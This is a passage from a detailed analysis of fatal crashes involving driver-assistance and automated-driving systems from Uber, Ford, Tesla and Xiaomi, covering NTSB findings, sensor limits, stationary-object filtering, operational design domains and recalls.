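Volvo ran a simulation for the investigation using the car's known position and speed and 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the video. The simulation assumed that the driver did nothing and calculated when City Safety would have recognised that Herzberg was on a collision path.

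In the simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations. Slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car did not have to stop completely. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo's system would have done much better than Uber's software, partly because it would have started braking 0.2 seconds before Uber's software identified an emergency. At the car's speed, that is nearly 4 metres. Volvo's warning would have come 2.3 seconds before Uber's alert.

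The simulation favoured Volvo's system, though, by assuming that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a steady speed. Perfect sensing is a large assumption at night. The simulated system recognised her at 50 metres, about 2.6 seconds before impact, once she was within range of the radar and in view of the camera. In the recording from Uber's own forward camera, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Volvo's camera was a different one and investigators who visited the site at night found it much easier to see there than the dashcam video suggests. But recognising her half a second later would have removed much of the advantage.

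The car was also slightly above the stated range of Volvo's pedestrian function, which could avoid or soften collisions at up to 43 mph. It was going between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated brakes came on. The function could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, or 30 mph for a cyclist. From 43.5 mph, that would leave an impact at about 14 to 16 mph, higher than the simulated result of under 10 mph. The NTSB does not explain the difference, though the planned slowing for the turn may account for some of it.

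Volvo had an interest in showing that its product worked, as Uber did in the simulation of its repaired software. For Volvo's system, however, the NTSB could also draw on outside tests. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment. At speeds up to 37 mph, the car avoided an adult crossing the road. This supports the claim that the system could recognise a crossing pedestrian, but the car in Tempe was travelling faster. In a test closer to the conditions of the crash, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 on a closed course at the correct speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across the road. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

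Together these tests make it likely that Volvo's AEB would at least have made the impact much less severe. They give less support to the figure of 17 in 20, which depends on perfect sensors and on 20 variations that Volvo chose. That figure is not an 85 per cent probability that Herzberg would have survived. The NTSB said only that the standard car "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

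### The lost redundancy and the repairs

The NTSB mainly criticized Uber for disabling Volvo's emergency braking while also limiting its own. Uber's system braked less hard than Volvo's, and only if braking would prevent the crash. The NTSB found it worse at avoiding collisions in some respects. It accepted that Uber had disabled Volvo's system because of technical difficulties, but objected that Uber had not replaced its "full capabilities".

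Uber's operator was supervising unfinished software that its makers expected to fail, but she had neither the forward collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking that back up an ordinary XC90 driver who looks away for five seconds. The NTSB found that both the rule on unavoidable crashes and switching off Volvo's system increased the risk of testing on public roads, but it included neither in the probable cause.

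By the time it resumed road tests in December 2018, Uber had reversed each of these decisions.

| Protection | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a detected emergency | One-second wait | No wait |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Braking when a crash is unavoidable | Alert and gradual slowdown | Maximum allowed braking, to soften the impact |
| Volvo's FCW and AEB | Off when the ADS was driving | On at all times |
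| Radar frequencies | Shared with Volvo's radars | Uber's radars moved to another frequency |
| Conflicting brake commands | No priority rule | Priority depends on the circumstances |

Within nine months of the crash, Uber and Volvo had thus solved both problems that had made their systems incompatible. Their original reasons may still have been honest, since the repair took work by both companies on the radars and the brakes. But engineers could fix the incompatibility, and Uber had been testing on public roads without fixing it.

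Uber first shortened the action suppression wait to less than a second and tested the effect, then removed action suppression altogether. The company reported no increase in false alarms or needless hard braking. However, it had little opportunity to find one on its slow one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, which could not show how often the new software would brake needlessly at 45 mph in ordinary city traffic.

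## Stopped vehicles that driver assistance does not brake for

Uber's engineers suppressed braking in a test car because they did not trust its alarms. Makers of ordinary cars also have to deal with unreliable alarms, and they commonly do so by giving little weight to objects that have not been detected moving. This keeps a car from braking for road signs, but it also means that a car on adaptive cruise control (ACC) can hit a stopped vehicle at full speed, as two Fords did just over a week apart in early 2024.

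### Why a stopped car resembles a bridge

Radar measures how fast an object is approaching from the change in frequency of its echo. If a car is doing 70 mph and a lorry ahead is doing 55, the lorry approaches at 15 mph, while the signs, barriers and bridges along the road approach at 70. If the lorry has stopped, it also approaches at 70 mph, so the radar can't use speed to distinguish it from those fixed objects.

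An object's position is of limited help in telling a stopped vehicle from a harmless fixed object, because an overpass spans the lane and a sign on the outside of a bend lies straight ahead until the road turns. The NTSB names false detection of fixed objects as one of radar's main limitations, and says that manufacturers may therefore design systems to delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle when only radar detects it.

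A camera can recognise the back of a car, but a distant car looks small in the image, and at night it may appear only as a pair of lights. ACC is supposed to slow the car gently, so at highway speed it must detect and identify a stopped vehicle from far away. At an assumed deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a car needs about 185 metres to stop from 75 mph, compared with less than 70 metres from 45 mph. Ford told the NTSB that long range brings "a greater probability of an incorrect target selection". Ford calls the needless slowing that results phantom deceleration, and gave its effect on surrounding traffic as a reason for limiting how ACC responds to stationary objects.

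### How a small error rate produces mostly false alarms

Stopped vehicles are rare compared with the harmless objects that resemble them, so even accurate software can brake for harmless objects more often than for stopped vehicles. Suppose a fleet of cars at highway speed encounters a million stationary objects that might be in its path, and ten of them are vehicles stopped in the lane. The table shows three possible software settings. The numbers in this example are invented.

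| Harmless objects mistaken for stopped vehicles | Stopped vehicles recognised | False brakings | True brakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 100 | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | about 10 | 5 |

In the first row, the software correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of harmless objects, but the fleet still brakes needlessly a hundred times for every real hazard. The strictest setting cuts the false brakings to ten, but these are still two-thirds of all brakings, and the cars fail to brake for half the stopped vehicles.

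Whether the first setting is worth having depends on how often drivers would have overlooked the stopped vehicle themselves. Suppose one needless braking in a thousand leads to a rear-end crash, so the fleet causes about one crash. If drivers would have overlooked one stopped vehicle in twenty, the ten true brakings prevent only half a crash, and the function causes more crashes than it prevents. If they would have overlooked three in ten, the same brakings prevent three crashes. Hitting a stopped car at 70 mph is also likely to be worse than a typical collision caused by needless braking, which strengthens the case for the first setting.

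An engineer designing cruise control for attentive drivers could therefore reasonably have it ignore stationary objects. That choice is harder to justify when the cruise control is part of a system that also steers and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, because more drivers will be looking elsewhere when a stopped car appears.

### Ford's filter and its emergency brake

Both Fords were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise. According to the NTSB, Ford designed the system's ACC not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. A vehicle counted as stationary only if the car's sensors had never registered it as moving. The exclusion therefore applied to a lorry that had stopped before the sensors first detected it, but not to one they had tracked as it braked to a halt in a queue.

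NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), a summary of the agency's defect investigation, gives the threshold as 62 mph. Neither agency explains the difference. It does not affect these cases because both cars were going faster than 70 mph.

The filter disabled a constraint the system already had, since ACC could slow for a stopped car at 60 mph. A driver who had often felt the car slow for stopped vehicles in slower traffic had little reason to suspect that it would not do so at 70 mph. The owner's manual warned that ACC "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but did not mention the speed threshold.

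Automatic emergency braking (AEB) had no such threshold. The manual said it could detect moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's maximum speed. But the software combined radar and camera data to rate its confidence in a detected vehicle from 0 to 5, and AEB required a 5. The manual warned that performance could degrade at night, particularly for vehicles without tail lights, but did not specifically describe any limit on AEB's response to stationary vehicles.

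Ford told investigators that it would not expect current driver-assistance systems to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle when conditions such as high speed, darkness and nearby manoeuvring traffic combined. BlueCruise nonetheless allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, day or night. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control was designed not to respond to stopped cars, and Ford did not expect automatic emergency braking to compensate after dark, so at night it was up to the driver to brake.

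### San Antonio: a clear road and no record of the sensors

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E was travelling in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance, on. A 1999 Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane, for reasons the NTSB could not establish. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked or steered to avoid the Honda. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, where the speed limit was 70 mph, and the Honda's driver died.

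The crash happened at night, but the road was straight, dry and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver some way ahead had seen the Honda and changed lanes in time. Investigators examined the Honda's bulbs and police video and concluded that at least some of its rear lights were probably on, so the manual's caution about vehicles without tail lights does not explain much here.

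The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station and spent most of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the navigation screen. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

A module that should have stored what the car's sensors detected, along with images from the forward camera, recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power as the cause, but police found the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards. The airbag and driver-monitoring modules did keep their records, which show no request for emergency braking. The NTSB inferred that the system had not detected a hazard. Without the sensor data, nobody can tell whether the sensors failed to detect the Honda or the software registered it and discounted it.

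Braking would have reduced the risk of serious injury even if it had come too late to stop the car. The NTSB estimated that emergency braking from 146 feet away would have cut the speed at impact from 74 to about 39 mph. It cited crash data in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76 per cent at the higher speed and less than 1 per cent at the lower.

### Philadelphia: registered at 0.4 seconds

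The second crash occurred at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around the two cars, lost control and hit the barriers further on. The Mach-E came up behind the Genesis in the left lane at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and struck the Elantra. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

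This time the module recorded the last two seconds. The table shows what the combined radar and camera system registered as the vehicle ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle registered ahead | Confidence (5 needed for AEB) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving; 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | 0 |
| 0.4 | Stationary; 15 m ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 | Stationary; 8 m ahead | 0 |
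| 0 | Stationary; collision warning requested | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis leaving the lane. The log shows no vehicle for about the next second, although the Elantra was stopped directly ahead. The car requested a forward collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, and the data do not show whether the warning sounded.

The log covers only the vehicle that the software treated as the one ahead in its lane, so the radar may have received earlier echoes from the Elantra that the software did not accept as a vehicle. A camera image saved one second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet away and the apparent shape of a person beside it. Investigators could make these out at only 120 by 160 pixels, but the camera software registered no threat and reported no fault or blockage. The NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from the radar alone.

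The person beside the car could not have triggered the brakes either, because pedestrian detection worked only up to 50 mph, according to the manual.

The car had registered the Elantra but did not brake, and by then a lower confidence threshold would have made little difference. Under the NTSB's braking assumptions (full force of 1 g after a 0.2-second delay), a car 15 metres away at this speed would have slowed by only about 6 mph before the impact. To stop in time, it had to start braking about 59 metres away, roughly 1.8 seconds before impact. The software therefore had to recognise the Elantra almost as soon as the Genesis moved aside, or earlier.

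It is uncertain how much earlier a response was possible. The shape of the road gave a view of at least 524 feet, about five seconds at 71 mph, but the Genesis may have blocked that view for part of the time. Investigators could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes because the log went back only two seconds.

The Ford's speed made the crash harder to avoid. At 45 mph the car could have stopped in about 25 metres, and ACC's filter would not have applied. Based on the Mach-E's results in existing tests, the NTSB concluded that at the speed limit the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash.

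### Emergency braking was on in both cars

The two crashes are easy to confuse with the Tempe case, where Volvo's emergency braking was off. The NTSB (2026) press release lists drivers' ability to turn off AEB while using BlueCruise among the problems, so a reader might reasonably assume that these two drivers had done so.

Both cars recorded that automatic emergency braking (AEB) was enabled and that it never requested braking. The software did not identify anything to brake for. The Philadelphia car also recorded that its driver had not overridden AEB with the steering or the accelerator. The NTSB criticised the switch that lets drivers turn AEB off as a risk to other drivers, but removing it would not have changed either crash.

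The result was consistent with how testers had examined the car. The US government's rating programme and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, tested AEB against a stopped vehicle at no more than 25 mph. Euro NCAP tested it at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all three programmes, but their ratings did not cover its behaviour at 70 mph. The NTSB called the failure to respond in the two crashes "not unexpected" and judged that the circumstances were likely beyond what the cars' systems could handle.

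### The probable causes and Ford's reply

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond to the stopped Honda because of distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. One contributing factor was the inability of the car's partial automation, including AEB, "to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle ahead." Another was the Honda's position in the lane, where its driver may have stopped because he was heavily intoxicated.

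In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB again found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond. It attributed this failure to the effects of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone, stemming from her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. The contributing factors were her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-management system properly with BlueCruise. The NTSB did not list the failure to detect the Elantra as a contributing factor.

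The NTSB does not explain why it treated the same failure differently in the two crashes. One possible reason is that the Honda stood in plain view for 12 seconds, while the Genesis may have hidden the Elantra until the last moments and the Ford's excess speed shortened the remaining time. The difference does not mean the NTSB found that the sensors did better in Philadelphia. The NTSB does not name the 65 mph filter in either statement of cause, although the "partial automation system" in the San Antonio finding includes ACC.

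Ford responded that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Noble in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*. This fits the evidence if it means no part broke. ACC ignored stationary vehicles because Ford had designed it to, and AEB stayed inactive because its conditions were not met. But a system can work as designed and still lack a protection its users expect, and the NTSB found deficiencies in how Ford implemented BlueCruise.

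Noble also reports that Ford said the functioning of AEB was not found to be a factor in either crash. For the San Antonio crash, this is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's text, which mentions AEB in a contributing factor.

NHTSA opened a defect investigation in April 2024. In January 2025 it moved the investigation to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis covering an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. The investigation was still open when the NTSB published its findings in spring 2026.

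NHTSA reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash, involving Mach-Es and comparable Ford models. Besides the two fatal crashes, it found four in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Two of those four cars had only Ford's hands-on system, which also relies on ACC, so the problem was not limited to hands-free driving. Many of the other reports were allegations that ACC had failed to respond to a stopped or slow vehicle. Drivers often said that this was unexpected, and that they had to brake hard or the car's emergency system had activated.

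These are owners' accounts, and NHTSA calls them allegations. If they are right, AEB sometimes braked when ACC had not, so it provided a backup in some conditions. The accounts also suggest that many attentive drivers did not know ACC's limits, which weakens the argument that the driver is there to compensate for them.

### Culver City: a stopped fire engine at 31 mph

Tesla's Autopilot, another partial automation system, had a similar failure at much lower speed. In January 2018, a Tesla Model S was following other vehicles in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A fire engine attending an earlier crash was stopped diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing. The vehicle ahead of the Tesla moved right to go around the fire engine three to four seconds before the Tesla hit it.

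According to Consumer Reports, the lane was apparently clear when the Tesla began to speed up from 21 mph towards the 80 mph its driver had set. It struck the fire engine at about 31 mph. The collision warning came 0.49 seconds before impact and automatic emergency braking did not engage, according to the Culver City Observer's *NTSB Issues Report on Tesla Crash with Culver City Fire Engine* (2019). The fire engine was empty, and the Tesla's driver reported no injuries.

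The software had been following a moving vehicle. When that vehicle left the lane, which engineers call a cut-out, the software had to recognise a stationary vehicle that it had never tracked in motion. Until it did, ACC treated the lane as empty and accelerated towards its set speed, as it normally does. Braking distance was not the problem, since a car braking from 21 mph at 1 g after a 0.2-second delay stops in about 6 metres. A filter like Ford's would not have been active either, because it applied only above 65 mph.

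A more cautious rule would have held the car's speed for a few seconds after the vehicle ahead changed lanes, particularly in heavy traffic, where a sudden lane change often means an obstruction. Holding 21 mph would have given the sensors more time and made any impact much less severe. The rule would not require the software to identify a fire engine, and it carries little risk of a rear-end crash because the car does not brake.

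The NTSB's report called stationary objects a "challenging scenario" for driver-assistance systems, as quoted in Westside Today's *National Transportation Safety Board releases on about 2018 crash*. The NTSB listed the probable cause as the driver's lack of response, due to inattention and overreliance on the system, together with an Autopilot design that let him disengage from driving and his use of the system contrary to Tesla's guidance. It did not include the failure to detect the fire engine.

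### Mountain View: an obstacle that was not a vehicle

Two months later, on 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. It entered the gore, the paved triangle between the main road and an exit, and hit a crash attenuator, a cushion on the end of a concrete barrier. The driver, who had been playing a game on his phone, died. Willems (2020), in *NTSB*, reports that the car was travelling at 71 mph and neither slowed nor alerted him. The crash happened at 9:27 a.m., so darkness cannot explain the failure.

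The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the collision-avoidance systems in the Mountain View car to detect a crash attenuator. This is an omitted constraint, because the car would not have braked even with higher detection confidence or better light. In the Ford crashes and at Culver City, by contrast, the software was meant to recognise the type of obstacle involved.

The probable cause of the Mountain View crash also differs from those of the other three. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* first lists Autopilot steering the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and then the driver's distraction and overreliance. Autopilot probably comes first because its steering created the danger. In the other crashes, the car stayed in its lane and failed to deal with something there.

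Tesla later changed Autopilot's software. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* lists better recognition of faded lane markings and a "Driveable Space" collision warning and avoidance system. The name "Driveable Space" suggests that the system checks whether the road ahead is clear, whatever may be blocking it. That would resemble what some engineers proposed after the Tempe crash, which was to rely less on object types. It would not eliminate false alarms, because the software must still determine whether a distant shape is on the road or above it.

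The NTSB also recommended that the government's rating programme test cars against common highway obstacles, including roadside safety hardware, as well as the usual vehicle targets. If every test target is the back of a car, a manufacturer can earn full marks with a system that does not respond to barriers. NHTSA (2020) replied to the recommendation by letter.

### Xiaomi: which objects the brakes respond to

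The same issue arose in China on 29 March 2025, when a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed at night on an expressway in Anhui province and three people died. Xiaomi said over the following days that the car had been travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) on its navigation-assisted driving system. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. The system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. The driver then took over, steered and braked, but the car hit a concrete barrier a few seconds after the warning. The last speed Xiaomi could confirm before the impact was about 97 km/h (60 mph).

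Xiaomi also said that the car's AEB did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers, rocks and animals, and compared this with similar functions in the industry. These obstacles include much of what is used to close a lane at roadworks. The car's expressway navigation system could therefore drive it at 72 mph towards objects that the AEB would not brake for.

This account comes from the manufacturer, and it does not show that the exclusions caused the deaths. The driving system detected an obstacle, which Ford's system in San Antonio did not do as far as the records show. The driver was already braking when the car hit the barrier, though AEB might have braked harder or sooner if it had covered the obstacle. By the simple calculation used for the Fords, a car travelling at 116 km/h needs about 60 metres to stop, a distance it covers in just under two seconds at that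 speed. The warning came only a few seconds before the impact, so the outcome would have depended on how quickly the brakes reached full force.

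## Limits left to the driver: roads, speeds and switches

Manufacturers often know where their driver-assistance systems stop working well and describe these limits in the owner's manual, but they decide separately whether the car enforces them. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) separates the limits on Tesla's Autopilot into "hard" constraints, which the car imposed automatically, and "soft" constraints, which were only cautions to the driver. A soft constraint has no effect if the driver hasn't read it, has forgotten it or disagrees with it.

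### Williston: Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. A lorry coming the other way turned left across its path. The Tesla hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which tore off its roof and killed its driver. The weather was clear, and the NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other, but the Tesla's driver did not brake or steer away.

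Forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) were on, but Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles ahead in the same lane, and they did not respond to the trailer. NHTSA surveyed a dozen other manufacturers, and none said that its AEB up to the 2016 model year was designed to brake for a vehicle crossing the car's path. On a test track, neither the Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to crossing vehicles. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect.

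Autopilot's design therefore omitted braking for crossing traffic, and drivers were supposed to make up for this by using it only on limited-access highways. Vehicles enter and leave these highways only by ramps, so no lorry should turn across the lanes. US-27A is a divided highway with two lanes each way, but vehicles can turn across oncoming traffic through openings in the median. Tesla enforced several conditions on Autopilot's use at the time, but it did not restrict Autopilot to limited-access highways.

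| Condition | How Tesla applied it in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Driver's seat belt fastened | Autopilot would not start without it |
| Speed limit known | If not, the car capped the cruise speed at 45 mph |
| Road with a centre divider | If not, the car capped the speed at 5 mph over the limit |
| Driver's hands on the wheel | Warnings, then a gradual stop if the driver ignored them all |
| Limited-access road | Instruction in the owner's manual |
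| No cyclists or pedestrians | Warning in the owner's manual |

Tesla's software identified the road and its speed limit from satellite positioning, commercial map data and camera readings of speed signs. Earlier in the trip, the driver had used State Road 24, which has no centre divider. The software classed that road as "non-preferred" and capped the speed there. It classed US-27A as "preferred" and would have allowed up to 90 mph, although the speed limit was 65. Tesla could have used the same information to keep Autopilot from starting on either road.

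The manual could also have been clearer. One warning restricted Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to "highways and limited-access roads", and most people would call US-27A a highway. Tesla explained in another passage that it meant highways with entry and exit ramps. A driver who had read only the first passage could reasonably think Autopilot was suitable for US-27A, and the car gave no sign that it wasn't.

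The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed to that overreliance by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

### The NTSB's recommendation and a second crash

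In September 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo to build in safeguards that restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for (Safety Recommendation H-17-41). Regulators had mainly applied the idea of an operational design domain (ODD) to Levels 3 to 5, but the NTSB argued that it mattered just as much at Level 2, where systems have more limitations. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to develop a way of verifying that manufacturers had included such safeguards (H-17-38).

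After the Williston crash, Tesla changed Autopilot so that the type of road affected how soon the car warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, in much the same way. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes the lorry pulling out of a private driveway at about 11 mph to cross US Highway 441, without fully stopping at the stop sign. The Tesla's driver did not react. The car hit the trailer at 69 mph and passed underneath, killing him.

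Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) notes that this five-mile stretch had about 34 intersections and private driveways. At 69 mph, a car passes one about every eight seconds on average. According to Tesla's analysis, Autopilot did not treat the lorry as a threat because Tesla had designed it for limited-access highways, where crossing traffic isn't a concern.

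The NTSB again named the lorry driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention as the probable cause. This time it also found that Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for had contributed to the crash. In the Williston report, the NTSB had described the same problem as the driver's use of Autopilot against Tesla's guidance. By 2019 Tesla had known about the risk for almost three years and had received a specific recommendation. The NTSB also listed NHTSA's failure to develop the verification method as a contributing factor.

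A road restriction would probably have helped in both crashes, because without Autopilot both drivers would have had to steer, and so to look at the road more often. But distracted drivers also hit crossing lorries in ordinary cars, and in both cases the lorry driver should have given way.

### Tesla's answer and the 2023 recall

Tesla did not accept that it should enforce a road limit. The company told investigators that ODD limits were not appropriate for a Level 2 system because the driver is responsible for judging where to use it, according to The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla's 'Completely Inadequate' Tech*. *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (Krisher, 2021) reports that the NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, complained in a letter to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the company had still not responded to the 2017 recommendations. The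 other five manufacturers had replied and said what action they would take, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

NHTSA, which can seek a recall, began investigating Autopilot again in August 2021 after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes one in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, in which a Tesla Model Y travelling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic hit the side of a turning lorry. The same kind of crash had happened at Williston seven years earlier. The agency compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with few limits on the system's use.

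In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, covering all its US models with Autosteer (recall 23V-838). The company acknowledged that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Its recall report describes Autosteer as "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", unless it is used with a separate feature for city streets. The remedy, a software update, made the warnings more prominent and added checks on drivers who used Autosteer elsewhere. It did not confine Autosteer to those highways, so the road limit was still largely a soft constraint.

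In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was an adequate remedy, including whether it dealt with the use of Autopilot in places the system was not designed for. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and the agency's own preliminary tests. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, which makes that part a soft constraint. In one comparison with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found that the update did not change when the car began to warn the driver, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

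The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 vehicles, nearly 99 per cent, as remedied by the end of 2025. That figure counts cars that received the update and does not show whether the update reduced misuse.

### Ford's mapped roads

Ford's BlueCruise makes hands-free driving available only on "Blue Zones", limited-access highways that have been mapped in detail and meet requirements for lane width and curvature. The NTSB praised this design because it does not depend on drivers following instructions. The agency had not sent recommendation H-17-41 to Ford, which sold no Level 2 cars in 2017.

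But the restriction applied only to hands-free driving. BlueCruise also has a mode that requires the driver to hold the wheel, and it works on most roads with suitable lane markings. A Ford driver could therefore use partial automation on a road like US-27A, as the Tesla driver did at Williston. Requiring hands on the wheel gives some protection, but it does not improve the car's ability to detect crossing traffic. The NTSB noted the risk of using this mode in unsuitable conditions, though the mode played no part in the Ford crashes.

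A map of permitted roads also doesn't account for temporary changes. The Philadelphia crash happened on a Blue Zone road, in a work zone with narrowed lanes and little shoulder. The lanes were still wide enough for BlueCruise, so hands-free driving was available. BlueCruise had no rule for reducing its speed or requiring more attention from the driver in a work zone. The NTSB criticised Ford for allowing hands-free driving in a work zone with a reduced speed limit.

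### Ford's speed settings

Ford also had a feature that could have limited the car's speed in the work zone. Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control reads speed limits from the map and road signs, and adjusts the cruise speed to match. If the two disagree, it follows the signs. Drivers could use BlueCruise without this feature, or set the feature to allow up to 20 mph over the limit.

In Philadelphia the car was travelling at about 72 mph. The map had a limit of 55 mph there, but clearly visible signs showed the work-zone limit of 45, so with the feature on, the car should have held a cruise speed of no more than 65. The car did not record whether the feature was active, but the NTSB inferred from its speed that the driver had not switched it on. In San Antonio the Ford was only about 5 mph over the limit, so investigators could not tell whether the feature was on.

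The table estimates how much difference the setting could have made in Philadelphia. It uses the NTSB's assumptions of a 0.2-second delay followed by braking at 1 g, but the calculations are not the NTSB's. The last column assumes that the delay began when the car was 15 metres from the stopped Hyundai Elantra, the distance at which the car's log first shows a stationary vehicle.

| Speed-limit control | Car's speed | Distance needed to stop | Impact speed if braking from 15 m |
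|---|---|---|---|
| Off, as on the night | 72 mph | 59 m | 66 mph |
| On, 20 mph over the limit | 65 mph | 49 m | 58 mph |
| On, 10 mph over the limit | 55 mph | 36 m | 45 mph |
| On, no tolerance | 45 mph | 25 m | 31 mph |

Switching the feature on at its loosest setting would have reduced the impact speed by only 8 mph, while holding the car to the posted limit would have more than halved it. The NTSB also concluded that the benefit depended on both turning the feature on and setting a smaller tolerance. The lower speeds would also have given the driver and the sensors more time to detect the Elantra. The filter that kept adaptive cruise control (ACC) from slowing for stationary vehicles would not have applied at 65 mph or less.

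This is the only optional Ford setting that the NTSB named in a statement of cause. The agency found that the setting's poor integration with BlueCruise contributed to the Philadelphia crash. The driver chose to speed, and Ford's design let the automation maintain that speed.

If the driver accelerated beyond the 80 mph limit for hands-free driving, the car switched to a hands-required mode, which kept the automated steering on up to 113 mph. The NTSB called 113 mph "clearly excessive" because it is well above the speeds at which automatic emergency braking can be expected to work, even under the new federal standard. The 113 mph limit was not a factor in either crash.

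### The emergency-brake switch

The Mach-E had a switch to turn off automatic emergency braking (AEB) but none for forward collision warning (FCW), which sounds a chime but doesn't brake.

The NTSB objected to the switch that lets drivers turn AEB off because using it removes a layer of protection when the driver may be paying less attention. This is a reasonable inference from how the system works, but the switch played no part in the two Ford crashes, so they provide no direct evidence for it. The NTSB also gives no figures for how many drivers turn AEB off, which would help show how much the switch matters.

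In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to change BlueCruise in new vehicles so that it requires AEB to be on. It also asked Ford to limit how far Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control lets the car exceed the speed limit, taking account of the system's capabilities and the complexity of the traffic and road, but did not specify a number. The NTSB separately asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle.

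Ford could meet the first request without removing the AEB switch by programming BlueCruise not to start, or to hand control back to the driver with a warning, whenever AEB is off. Tesla's Autopilot already had a similar rule for the seat belt in 2016. Drivers could still turn AEB off, but would then have to drive without partial automation. The request covers only new vehicles, so even if Ford agreed, cars already on the road could still allow BlueCruise to run with AEB off.

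### Tesla's rolling stops

One Tesla setting made the software itself break a traffic law, whereas the settings described so far removed a protection or let the driver exceed a limit. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a Level 2 system that also steers on city streets, had an option to roll slowly through some stop signs. Tesla introduced the option in October 2020 and recalled it in early 2022, when 53,822 vehicles had the software.

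With the option on, the car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla allowed this only if the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good enough, and every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

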